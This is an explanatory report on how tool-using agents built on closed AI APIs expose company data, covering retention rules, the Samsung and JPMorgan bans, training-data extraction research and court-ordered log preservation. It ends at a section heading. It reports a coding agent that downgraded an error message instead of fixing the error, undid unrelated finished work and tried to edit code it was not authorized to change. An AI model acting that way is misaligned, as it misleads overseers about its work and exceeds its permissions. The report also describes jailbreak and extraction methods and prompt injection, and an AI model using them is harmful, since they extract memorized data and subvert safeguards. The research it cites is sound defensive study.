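# Data exposure and robustness risks of closed AI model APIs, and their effect on the industrial use of tool-using agents

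## What a tool-using agent sends to the company that runs its model

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Many businesses use one through a closed API (application programming interface). The company that trained the model, called the provider, keeps the trained parameters, or weights, on its own machines and sells access over the network. The customer's software sends text to the provider and gets text back. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many writers call such models "open-source", though their makers usually withhold the training data and code. Running an open-weight model on machines that a firm owns, or rents and controls, is called self-hosting or "running locally".

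The choice matters most for tool-using agents, programs in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a database query, and reads the result before choosing the next. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, wrote that the "security and robustness risks" of exposing internal workflows and information to closed APIs "substantially constrained" the industrial adoption of such systems. The researchers, all at the AI hardware maker SambaNova Systems, gave this as their reason for trying to make open models good at using tools.

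Data exposure here means that company information becomes readable to someone outside the company's control, whether or not anyone misuses it. An ordinary closed API exposes data by design, since the provider's machines have to read a request to answer it. Deployments differ in how much data they send, how long the provider keeps it and who else can access it.

### The agent loop

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the loop into five steps. The customer firm's software sends the model a goal and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model returns a tool call, which names one tool and gives values for its arguments. The firm's software executes the call, then sends the result to the model in a second request. The model returns either a final answer or more tool calls. If it returns more calls, the loop repeats.

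The provider can receive rows from a firm's database without having access to it. The firm can keep the database behind its firewall, run every query with its own code under its own permissions, and truthfully tell an auditor that no outsider can log in. The agent still sends the query results to the provider, because the model needs them to choose the next step. Each new request contains the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's earlier tool calls and their results, which together are called the context.

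A firm can keep a tool on its private network and still send the tool's results to the company that runs the model, and some products make this easier to overlook. OpenAI, for example, offers a tunnel that connects its models to tool servers on a firm's private network without opening those servers to the public internet. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Whatever they return still enters the context of a model on OpenAI's machines.

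### One sentence about an invoice

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks an agent to find out why Harlow Ltd underpaid invoice 4471. Harlow owed €48,200 and paid €45,790. The agent needs ten requests to the model to discover that a sales manager gave Harlow a 5 percent discount for a late delivery and never told accounts. Assume the first request holds 3,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and each step adds 1,500, counting both the model's tool call and the result.

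| Request | New material in the request | Tokens sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm's standing instructions to the agent, tool descriptions with database field names, the clerk's sentence | 3,000 |
| 2 | Invoice and customer record: address, bank details, credit limit, internal risk rating | 4,500 |
| 3 | Error message from a faulty payments query, including the database address, user name and password | 6,000 |
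| 4 | Harlow's payments for the year | 7,500 |
| 5 | E-mails between accounts and Harlow | 9,000 |
| 6 | Warehouse delivery record | 10,500 |
| 7 | Contract clause on late delivery | 12,000 |
| 8 | Credit notes issued to Harlow | 13,500 |
| 9 | E-mails between sales and Harlow, one of which mentions another customer's discount | 15,000 |
| 10 | Internal e-mail in which the sales manager confirms the 5 percent | 16,500 |

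The requests add up to 97,500 tokens, of which 16,500 are distinct. The clerk typed eight words.

The two totals differ because each request repeats the content of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that its interface is stateless, so the developer always sends the full history. With a starting context of *S* tokens, *a* tokens added per step and *n* requests, the firm transmits *nS + a·n(n − 1)/2* tokens, of which only *S + a(n − 1)* are distinct content. The number of tokens transmitted grows with the square of the number of steps. An investigation of twenty requests would transmit 345,000 tokens, of which 31,500 are distinct.

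The 97,500-token total counts repeated text, so it overstates how much confidential information the provider learns. Repetition does, however, create more copies of that information. Harlow's bank details are sent in nine separate requests, and if the provider logs requests, they can end up in nine log entries.

The instructions and tool descriptions in the first row of the table contain no customer data, but they show how the firm works, including which disputes an agent may settle, what the firm records about a customer, and which systems hold which data. Xu and colleagues' claim covers workflows as well as information, and the workflows are sent in these instructions and descriptions.

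Much of the rest was unnecessary. The model did not need Harlow's credit limit or risk rating to explain a €2,410 shortfall, but the lookup tool returned the whole record. OpenAI lets developers choose the format of a tool's result, so the firm could have written a tool that returns only an amount, a date and a reference. The firm could also use its own code to fill in arguments it already knows, as the same guide recommends. How much an agent exposes therefore depends partly on how carefully developers write its tools, and a firm can improve those tools without changing its model or provider.

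### Passwords in the context

The password in request 3 is a realistic example. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. Skills are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. The researchers searched the code and descriptions for credentials, ran suspicious packages in a sandbox with fake keys, and reviewed by hand whatever leaked. They confirmed that 520 skills, about 3 percent of the sample, leaked credentials. Of the 1,371 issues that came from carelessness rather than malice, 1,007 came from debug logging, where a developer prints a token to the screen while testing and forgets to delete that line of code. On an ordinary computer the token would just appear on screen, but agent frameworks capture printed output and put it in the model's context. With a closed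 API, the next request then sends the token to the provider.

The route is the same for public add-ons and a firm's own tools, but public add-ons may well be less carefully built, so the 3 percent figure is a poor guide to how often this happens inside companies.

Once a credential is in the context, it is hard to remove. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces it into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, all of which developers built to store data. The paper proposes a vault that lets the model output only the name of a connection, while trusted software outside the model attaches the credential when it sends the request to that one service. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes such a vault, and they tested it with only 16 probes, all of which it passed. But their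 argument depends little on the test, because a secret that never enters the context cannot reach the provider by that path, whoever hosts the model. The vault does not protect the invoice, the e-mails or the contract, because the model has to read them.

### Caching and stored conversations

Prompt caching lowers the cost of resending the same text ten times. The provider saves the intermediate numbers that the model computed for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later request starts with the same text. For most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write a token to the cache and 0.1 times to read it back. If every repeated token in the invoice case came from the cache, the input would cost as much as 28,725 tokens at the normal price instead of 97,500, a saving of about 70 percent.

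Caching lowers the cost but does not reduce the exposure, because the firm's software must still send the entire prompt for the provider to check that the opening matches. It also adds to the data stored, since OpenAI may keep the saved numbers for up to 24 hours, in encrypted form, on the machine that computed them. These numbers are not the text itself, but OpenAI computed them from the instructions, messages and tool results.

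The other way to avoid resending is to let the provider keep the conversation. A developer who uses OpenAI's Responses interface can pass a reference to the previous response and send only what is new. OpenAI then has to store the earlier material, which it does for 30 days by default. The 30-day limit doesn't apply if the developer attaches the material to a conversation object. OpenAI still bills for all the earlier tokens. Anthropic is testing a shorter-lived version, in which a thread expires five minutes after its last request and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

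### What OpenAI keeps, and for how long

OpenAI publishes its retention rules for developers in unusual detail, so they are a good example of what a customer agrees to. Retention is the provider's storage of requests and answers after it has processed them. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through the API unless the customer opts in. This addresses the common fear that a model trained on a firm's secrets will reveal them to a competitor. The training policy does not affect storage, which takes two forms.

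OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs by default for all API use to detect violations of its usage policies. These logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or a third party. Application state is the data a feature must save to work, such as an uploaded file.

A customer can ask OpenAI for zero data retention (ZDR). If OpenAI approves the customer, it keeps their content out of its abuse logs and, on eligible services, stores no application state beyond some listed exceptions. Eligibility depends on the endpoint, the network address to which the customer's software sends its request.

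| Endpoint | Abuse logs | Application state | Eligible for ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions (plain responses, older interface) | 30 days | None, apart from listed exceptions | Yes |
| Responses (plain responses, newer interface) | 30 days | 30 days by default; the developer can switch this off | Yes |
| Embeddings (numerical summaries of text, for search) | 30 days | None | Yes |
| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
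| Agents | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Files | 30 days | Until deleted, or until an expiry date the developer sets | No |
| Vector stores (searchable indexes of documents) | 30 days | Until deleted | No |

OpenAI's Responses endpoint stores application state for 30 days by default, although OpenAI's table lists this storage as "None, see below for exceptions" and mentions the 30-day period only in the exceptions. The default matters for agents in particular because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model supports tool calling only through Responses. Chat Completions ordinarily stores no application state, so when a firm moves an agent from Chat Completions to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI starts storing the agent's application state for 30 days unless the firm sets the `store` parameter to false. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI treats that parameter as false whatever the request contains.

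ZDR therefore covers plain exchanges of text but not most of the features an agent builder would want, such as managed agents, stored conversations, uploaded files and document indexes. OpenAI warns that the ineligible endpoints may still store application state even when a customer has ZDR switched on. A firm that wants the provider to store nothing has to keep the history and documents on its own systems and resend them with each request, which again means sending the 97,500 tokens described above.

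ZDR also has limits where it applies. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review. It also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, with advance written notice, and in one version of that arrangement its staff may read content that classifiers flag. Anthropic likewise excludes certain "Covered Models" from ZDR. The stated reason is safety. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, so a system that keeps no record of them cannot detect those risks. It also previews an automated check meant to work without ending ZDR. ZDR is a contract term that a provider can revise, so firms that rely on it should plan for changes.

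When an agent uses a third party's MCP server, the data it sends there fall under that party's retention policy, even if the customer has zero data retention with OpenAI. A customer can also pay OpenAI to process and store its data within Europe, but that guarantee doesn't cover data sent to the tool server. By default, OpenAI requests approval before it shares data with such a server, though developers can turn the approvals off to save time.

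### Six places where the data can get out

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that anyone evaluating privacy must specify where the data are, because leaks from context windows, logs, memories and tool outputs need different remedies.

Data can leak in transit even though the connection is encrypted, because an eavesdropper may learn something from the timing and size of the messages (a side channel). The data sometimes also passes through companies other than the provider. For customers who choose US or European processing, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to ensure that data is decrypted inside the region.

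The next point of exposure is the provider's storage, and three others depend on it. Staff can read the stored data, courts can order the company to produce it or keep it for longer, and thieves can steal it. The possibility of court orders is why OpenAI's 30-day limit on keeping logs has an exception for legal requirements. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorized access to its store of customers' secrets. It had to treat its customers' keys as exposed and advised the affected users to replace them, although Kenney and colleagues point out that this does not prove that anyone took or abused every secret.

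ZDR reduces all of these risks, where a firm can get it and where it covers the endpoint. If no stored copy exists, a court can demand little, and a thief must take the data while they are being processed. OpenAI also promises that its personnel cannot review ZDR customers' content, though customers have to take this largely on trust. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list an insider or operator with privileged access to logs, prompts and data stores as a separate type of attacker. The defenses they name are separation of duties, audit logs, access control, approval workflows and key management. With a closed API, the provider is responsible for nearly all of these. Key management is a partial exception, since OpenAI lets customers encrypt stored application state with their own keys.

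Self-hosting removes the provider from all of these points. The firm still faces its existing risks from storage, insiders, courts and thieves, but a second company no longer holds the same data.

Self-hosting does much less to limit exposure at the sixth point, the agent's own tools. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read from one tool and send to another. In one case, a user asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment, and the agent also sends the card number and security code. The researchers count data as over-exposed if the agent sends them to a third party when the user did not mean to share them and the task did not require them. They tested 2,337 paths between tools in five existing agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and found over-exposure in 759, or 32 percent. In those cases, almost 80 percent of the transmitted fields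 were over-exposed. A panel of language models decided which data were necessary, so the exact share depends on their judgment. On test agents for which the researchers knew the right answers, the method's findings were correct about 92 percent of the time.

The 32 percent figure does not include what the provider receives, because Lin and colleagues treat the parts of an agent that work solely for the user as belonging to the user's side and look only at outsiders, such as the recipient of an e-mail. Moving the model in-house would therefore not by itself reduce the figure.

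Models can also include unnecessary details in their tool calls. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports a test of three commercial models on 20 everyday tasks. In 10 of the tasks, all three models included personal information that the tool did not need. One weather lookup contained a street address and a note about a cardiology appointment, when the city name would have been enough. Anthropic states that it logs both the parameters of tool calls and the responses for connectors, which link its Claude models to outside services. Unnecessary details can therefore reach the provider's logs as well as the tool's owner.

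These are accidents, but an attacker can deliberately cause the same result through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that the model follows them as if they came from the user.

### Two senses of robustness

Xu and colleagues paired security with robustness but did not define robustness where they made the claim. The word can refer to service robustness, which is whether the hosted model stays available and keeps behaving as it did when the firm tested it, or to the largely unrelated attack robustness, which is whether a model keeps to its task when someone tries to manipulate it.

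Service robustness includes correct behavior as well as uptime. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate availability, which is keeping the service up, from integrity, which includes the correctness of the model's behavior and of the arguments it passes to tools. A provider that alters a model can damage integrity without affecting availability, even when there is no attacker. Agents are more sensitive to this than chatbots because their errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, ten steps in a row succeed about 90 percent of the time. If the success rate per step falls to 97 percent, which a casual user might never notice, the ten-step rate falls to about 74 percent.

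Some changes create work for the firm even when the provider announces them in advance. OpenAI shut down its interface for generating videos in September 2026, and it has deprecated its built-in connectors to services such as Gmail and Dropbox for models released after September 1. A firm that hosts its own model avoids such changes because downloaded weights stay the same until the firm replaces them, but it has to keep the machines running itself.

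Running the model locally offers no comparable protection against manipulation, because a forged instruction in a supplier's e-mail enters a local model's context just as it enters a remote one's. The risk depends on how well the model resists manipulation and on what the agent has permission to do.

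## Samsung's ban on outside AI tools and its reversal

In spring 2023, Samsung Electronics employees pasted confidential material into OpenAI's ChatGPT. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, recounts two cases from the Korean press. One employee uploaded source code for help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to have ChatGPT write the minutes. Farooqui (2025) describes an employee who entered code to understand yields, the share of manufactured chips that work. Samsung had begun letting staff use ChatGPT only that year, and one of its first responses was to limit how much they could enter.

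OpenAI's terms at the time let it train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT, and the company asked users not to share sensitive information. Farooqui concludes that some of Samsung's source code became part of ChatGPT's training data, but the terms only permitted this, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI did it.

### The ban and the in-house substitute

On May 1, 2023, Samsung told staff in a memo that they could no longer use tools like ChatGPT for work and could lose their jobs for violations. Gurman (2023) first reported the ban in the Bloomberg article *Samsung Bans Staff's AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak*, writing that Samsung was concerned that data on outside servers is hard to retrieve and delete and might be disclosed to other users. Samsung called the ban temporary in a revised memo. It also promised to build its own tools for translating and summarizing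 documents.

Samsung's chip division was the first to act. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Introduce Customized AI Replacing ChatGPT Within This Year*, it planned in June 2023 to have its own language model within the year. The model was to be at least as good as GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. By May 2024 the division had an in-house assistant, DS Assistant, which the division's president praised in a post that The Asia Business Daily quoted. Samsung also developed a model called Gauss and steered employees toward it. Song (2026), in *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'*, reports that Samsung and its rival SK Hynix both ran internal services based on open-source models during these years.

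This part of the story supports Xu and colleagues' argument. Samsung, a large manufacturer, blocked the outside service after company data was exposed, and invested in models it could run itself. Running the model locally would also have prevented the original exposure, since the code and meeting contents would have stayed on Samsung's machines.

### From exceptions to a general rollout

Samsung loosened the ban well before announcing its end. By May 2025, Farooqui reports, Samsung Electronics, Samsung Display and the battery maker Samsung SDI were letting some employees use ChatGPT under separate security rules. Most of these employees worked with AI technologies, and few worked on product development. In June 2025 the Device eXperience (DX) division, which makes phones and appliances, began testing a coding agent. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces AI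 Coding Assistant 'Cline' for Developers*, the agent was Cline, an open-source program that Samsung had adapted to its own security system. Cline supplies the agent loop and can work with many models, local or remote, so the choice of Cline did not by itself determine where the code was sent.

In April and May 2026, Samsung gave 2,500 employees a trial of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, then ran a preference survey. Digital Today reports that the company decided to grant access only to people who had completed security training. DX opened all three services to its staff on June 12. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) cites an official who said Gauss stayed in use alongside them because it connects to the company's internal systems.

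The largest step came on June 21, when Samsung Electronics extended access to every employee in Korea and every employee of its DX division worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026). They would get ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI called the rollout one of its largest deployments to date.

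The reversal allowed the use of Codex, which can expose more data than the chatbot use of early 2023 that Samsung had banned. A coding agent selects which files to open, so the model may receive much more than an employee would have chosen to paste into a chatbot.

### Whether the chip engineers got it too

Reports from June 2026 disagree on the timetable for outside AI services in Samsung's semiconductor division, which holds the company's most valuable secrets. Nam wrote on June 11 that the division had no fixed date for them. A day later, Song reported that it was already using Claude, hoped to add ChatGPT that month and planned to add Gemini by the end of the year. Song's second article, *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026), published on June 16, still described the division as working toward ChatGPT. TechBriefly (2026) gives June 12 as the date the division opened access to ChatGPT, which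 is hard to reconcile with Song's later report.

According to OpenAI's announcement, the agreement covers all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea. This includes the company's semiconductor division, since OpenAI lists no exception. Chip staff outside Korea are not included in the announced agreement, because its worldwide part applies only to DX. Samsung may still restrict what its chip engineers do with the tools, and a supplier's press release would be unlikely to mention such rules.

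By then, Samsung's chip engineers were already using an agent that ran on a closed model. System LSI, the Samsung business that designs processors, gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to its software developers in May 2026 and later extended it to chip design and verification. *Samsung accelerates SoC design in South Korea with Claude, narrowing Qualcomm gap* (Jeong, 2026) reports that one verification job, which engineers expected to take more than a month, took two days. The reported successes are few and selected, so they are weak evidence of the average gain. TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design* also reports that the agent downgraded an error message instead of fixing the error, undid finished work unrelated to its task, and tried to edit code it wasn't authorized to change. Samsung's engineers review everything the agent produces before it can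 affect existing designs, which catches bad output but doesn't protect data the agent has already sent to the model.

SK Hynix has been more cautious. In June 2026 it was considering ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot, but it reportedly still restricted access to outside AI agents. Its chief executive planned to introduce outside AI gradually, starting with areas unrelated to what the Korean government calls national core technologies. An industry official told Song that chipmakers are highly sensitive to any transmission of information to external servers. This restriction is the closest match in the Korean reports to what Xu and colleagues described, because it applies specifically to agents and the stated reason is data exposure.

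### Why Samsung changed its mind

Samsung still sends data to OpenAI when it uses ChatGPT, but it bought a version with better terms and controls and trained its staff. It accepted the remaining risk because it thought falling behind was worse. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, told Song that chip companies in general adopt AI tools despite the security risks because they judge the benefits to be large enough.

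Samsung also had commercial reasons to get along with OpenAI. It supplies memory chips for OpenAI's data centers, and AI News' *Samsung opens ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex access after AI restrictions* (2026) reports that an affiliate, Samsung SDS, resells ChatGPT Enterprise in Korea. Samsung has an interest in being seen to trust the product, so its reversal is weaker evidence that the risk has shrunk than the same decision by a customer without those ties would be.

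### JPMorgan's restriction

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023, more than two months before Samsung's ban. CNN (2023), in *JPMorgan restricts employee use of ChatGPT*, reported that the bank had compliance concerns about third-party software and was not responding to a particular incident.

JPMorgan took less time than Samsung to return to outside AI models. In 2024 it introduced LLM Suite, its own portal for employees to use other companies' models, starting with OpenAI's. More than 60,000 employees had access by that August (Son, 2024, *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant powered by ChatGPT maker OpenAI*). Teresa Heitsenrether, the executive in charge of data and AI, told Son that the bank had set up the service to keep its data from being used to train the model. She also wanted to avoid depending on any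 one provider. Son reported for CNBC that by September 2025 about 250,000 employees had access, the portal offered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the bank had begun to deploy agents for multistep tasks.

Samsung and JPMorgan both ended up using models hosted by other companies. Samsung kept its own model, Gauss, alongside them, while JPMorgan put its own software between its employees and the closed models.

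### Two bans on a chatbot

Xu and colleagues cited both restrictions to support their claim about industrial adoption. That claim was about agents that a firm builds on an API, but both restrictions concerned employees typing into a chatbot. The difference mattered in 2023 because OpenAI's policy of not training on API data by default, in force since March of that year, did not cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. If the Samsung employee with the faulty database had sent the same code through the API in April, OpenAI would still have received and stored it, but would not have trained on it by default.

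Gordon notes that in the week before Samsung's memo, OpenAI announced a setting that let ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training, and said it would opt business subscribers out automatically. A firm worried only about training could have switched to a business subscription. But Samsung was worried about data it could not retrieve or delete, which was harder to address because a provider can store text without training on it.

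The bans are good evidence that large firms feared data exposure enough to give up a useful tool for a while, but they are only indirect evidence about agents.

### How training text comes back out of a model

Both bans arose from the fear that the provider would train a model on a customer's text and that someone else would then get the text out of the model. Researchers have repeatedly shown that people can extract training text from models.

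A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. The probability that it produces a whole passage is the product of these:

*P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)*

Training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. The model usually learns general patterns, but it can also nearly memorize a particular passage. If it gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5, which would be good for ordinary prose, the chance of reproducing the passage exactly is about one in a quadrillion. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 61 percent, and anyone who prompts the model with the start of the passage may get the rest.

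Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 samples of text and looked for ones that were suspiciously easy for the model to predict, such as text to which GPT-2 gave a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They searched the web for 1,800 of these samples and checked the matches against the training data with OpenAI's help. They found that 604 of the 1,800 were memorized, including some with people's names and contact details. Some of the memorized strings came from a single document, though they might appear in it many times.

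ChatGPT's further training as an assistant hid memorized text without removing it. The model looked safer at first because it rarely recited training data in ordinary conversation. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it produced other text instead, some of it straight from its training data. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text in a nine-terabyte collection from the web. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct examples for about $200 in API fees.

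Later models also memorize training data. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models from 2025 the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77 percent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 about 70 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost 96 percent of one book, but only after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4 percent before refusing to continue.

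A famous novel is close to the worst case, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in their training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. Samsung code that an employee pasted once would probably be hard to recover. An agent's logs would be riskier to train on, because they can hold many copies of the same details, as with Harlow's bank details in the invoice example. Developers commonly remove duplicates before training, which would reduce that risk.

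A competitor would also struggle to tell Samsung's real source code from plausible invention, because it would have no copy to compare the output with. The researchers could confirm a match because they had the original text, or a great deal of the public web, to check against. Passwords are an exception, because a thief can test them by trying to log in.

If the provider keeps a promise not to train on a customer's data, no prompt can extract that data from the model's weights. However, the customer cannot inspect the training data to check whether the provider has kept the promise.

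### The warnings of July 2026

By 2026 the major providers had been making that promise to business customers for years, and the fear had broadened. Some executives now worry that a provider will learn how their business works and help their competitors or become one, even if it never reproduces text from their documents. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, traces much of the year's anger to Anthropic's decision in June to store conversations with its most powerful models for 30 days.

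In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, Satya Nadella and Alex Karp, warned companies that relying on models from the leading AI laboratories put their intellectual property at risk. Nadella said that customers "essentially pay for intelligence twice, once with money" and again with the proprietary knowledge they must reveal to make the model useful. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they do not train on enterprise data.

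Nadella's and Karp's companies both gain if customers come to see a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic as dangerous. Microsoft develops its own models and rents out cloud machines on which firms can run other developers' models. Palantir sells software that manages how a company's data reaches a model.

Nadella is right that a useful agent needs proprietary knowledge, as the invoice example showed, but there is little public evidence on whether the provider then learns from it. Data security experts told Forlini that providers may have subtler ways to gain insight into how customers operate, without training on the data directly. This is plausible, since a provider could, for instance, notice which tasks its customers automate most and build a product for those tasks. A no-training clause may not forbid this, so a firm that cares about it needs a contract that also limits how the provider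 may analyze usage.

Forlini finds that companies are responding by taking more interest in "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from running open-weight models in their own cloud accounts to owning the chips. Rob Gregory, the security chief of the advisory firm Optiv, said that companies gain control this way but take on responsibility in exchange. They have to run the system themselves and may have to accept a weaker model.

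### The enzyme that two groups found

A dispute in September 2026 seemed to show a provider learning from a user's secrets. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

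Mestre questioned how much credit the AI deserved but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (The New York Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

The overlap cannot show whether anything leaked. If the enzyme system is in the DNA data, two competent groups can find it independently, as has often happened in science. The Copenhagen team's conversations do show that Anthropic's machines received the idea. To contribute to the discovery, the idea would have had to pass through the model's training or a person who read the transcripts, and Anthropic denies both. Outsiders cannot check these denials because the training data and access logs belong to Anthropic.

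Better evidence could exist. If the team shared its work only after Anthropic had finished collecting the model's training data, Claude could not have learned about the work from training. If Claude could reproduce an arbitrary detail from the unpublished work, such as a private nickname for a gene or an uncorrected mistake, coincidence would be a poor explanation, because such details are not in the DNA.

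A firm can prepare such a test in advance. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) planted random numbers, called "canaries", in training text and then checked whether the model found them more probable than the alternatives. A customer could put a random nine-digit number into the documents it sends to a provider and run the same check on the provider's next model. A model that had never seen the number would have a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking it first among the billion possibilities, so a first-place rank would be very strong evidence that the model was trained on the documents. A low rank would prove little, since models forget most of what they see only once. The check also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to particular tokens, which providers of closed models often restrict.

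## Customer logs kept by court order in New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can require a provider to keep a customer's text even if the provider never trains on it. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to stop deleting its output logs, the records of users' prompts and the models' responses. The order came in a copyright suit, and it covered requests that businesses had sent through the API, even though these users were not parties to the suit.

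The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training their models on its articles, and other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers also alleged that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users, and OpenAI's logs of its users' conversations were the obvious place to look for proof. In American civil suits, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called discovery, and must not destroy such records in the meantime.

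The court first ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In later orders, it required OpenAI to hand over samples of older ChatGPT conversations. News reports often conflate these two requirements.

| | Preservation order, May 2025 | Order for 20 million logs, November 2025 | Order for 88 million logs, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI had to do | Stop deleting | Hand over | Hand over |
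| Products | ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team; API without ZDR | Consumer ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Age of the logs | About April to September 2025 | December 2022 to November 2024 | From before OpenAI added a filter against reciting protected text |
| Removal of personal details | Not required | Required | Required, by a method the parties had to agree on |

### The order to stop deleting

The publishers first asked the court in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep every conversation. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, refused, but she asked OpenAI whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. She still had no clear answer by May, and in an *Order* dated May 13, Wang (2025) told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require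 it.

Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider. She returned to a worry she had raised in January, that people who use ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete those chats. If they delete their chats more often than other users do, the surviving chats will understate how often ChatGPT recites articles, however large the sample.

OpenAI (2025) called this speculation in its brief of May 23. The publishers had not identified any ordinary user who did it, and by their own estimate at most 0.006 percent of conversations could bear on their claims. OpenAI offered to test the theory by drawing two anonymized samples, one from the chats it normally keeps and one that also included chats due for deletion. The publishers rejected the offer. The offer seems reasonable, since comparing the samples could have shown whether deleted chats were different. However,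 with so few relevant chats, the samples would have had to be very large.

The two sides also disagreed about proportionality, the rule that the burden of discovery must match its value to the case. OpenAI argued that the burden included months of engineering work and its users' loss of control over their data. Spark Innovations, a company that used ChatGPT, asked to join the case to protect its trade secrets. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had become its customer in June 2023, under a contract that barred OpenAI from saving some of the newspaper's conversations. On June 3 OpenAI took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order later that month.

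### Which customers it covered

In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), told API customers that the order affected them unless they had zero data retention (ZDR). For a firm running the invoice agent without ZDR, the 30-day limit on logs no longer applied. The database password and the nine copies of Harlow's bank details could stay with OpenAI indefinitely.

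The order did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had stored none of their data. The court also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. In a July 9 motion, the publishers recount that OpenAI denied having "possession, custody, or control" of the Enterprise logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). A party generally has to preserve only what it controls, so this denial probably explains the exemption. Enterprise chats pass through OpenAI's machines just as API requests do, so the contract terms seem to have mattered more than the location of the data.

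The two sides then negotiated an end to the continuing duty. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on October 9, let OpenAI resume normal deletion as of September 26. OpenAI must still keep what it had already set aside, with no end date, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, most of them news sites.

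Lightcap says the stored data is from April through September 2025. It probably starts in April because requests up to 30 days old were still awaiting deletion when the order arrived on May 13. Only a small legal and security team can open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. The amount of API traffic in the data is unclear. OpenAI told the court in May that it had started setting aside certain ChatGPT conversations, but that covering every user and product would take months.

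### Twenty million conversations

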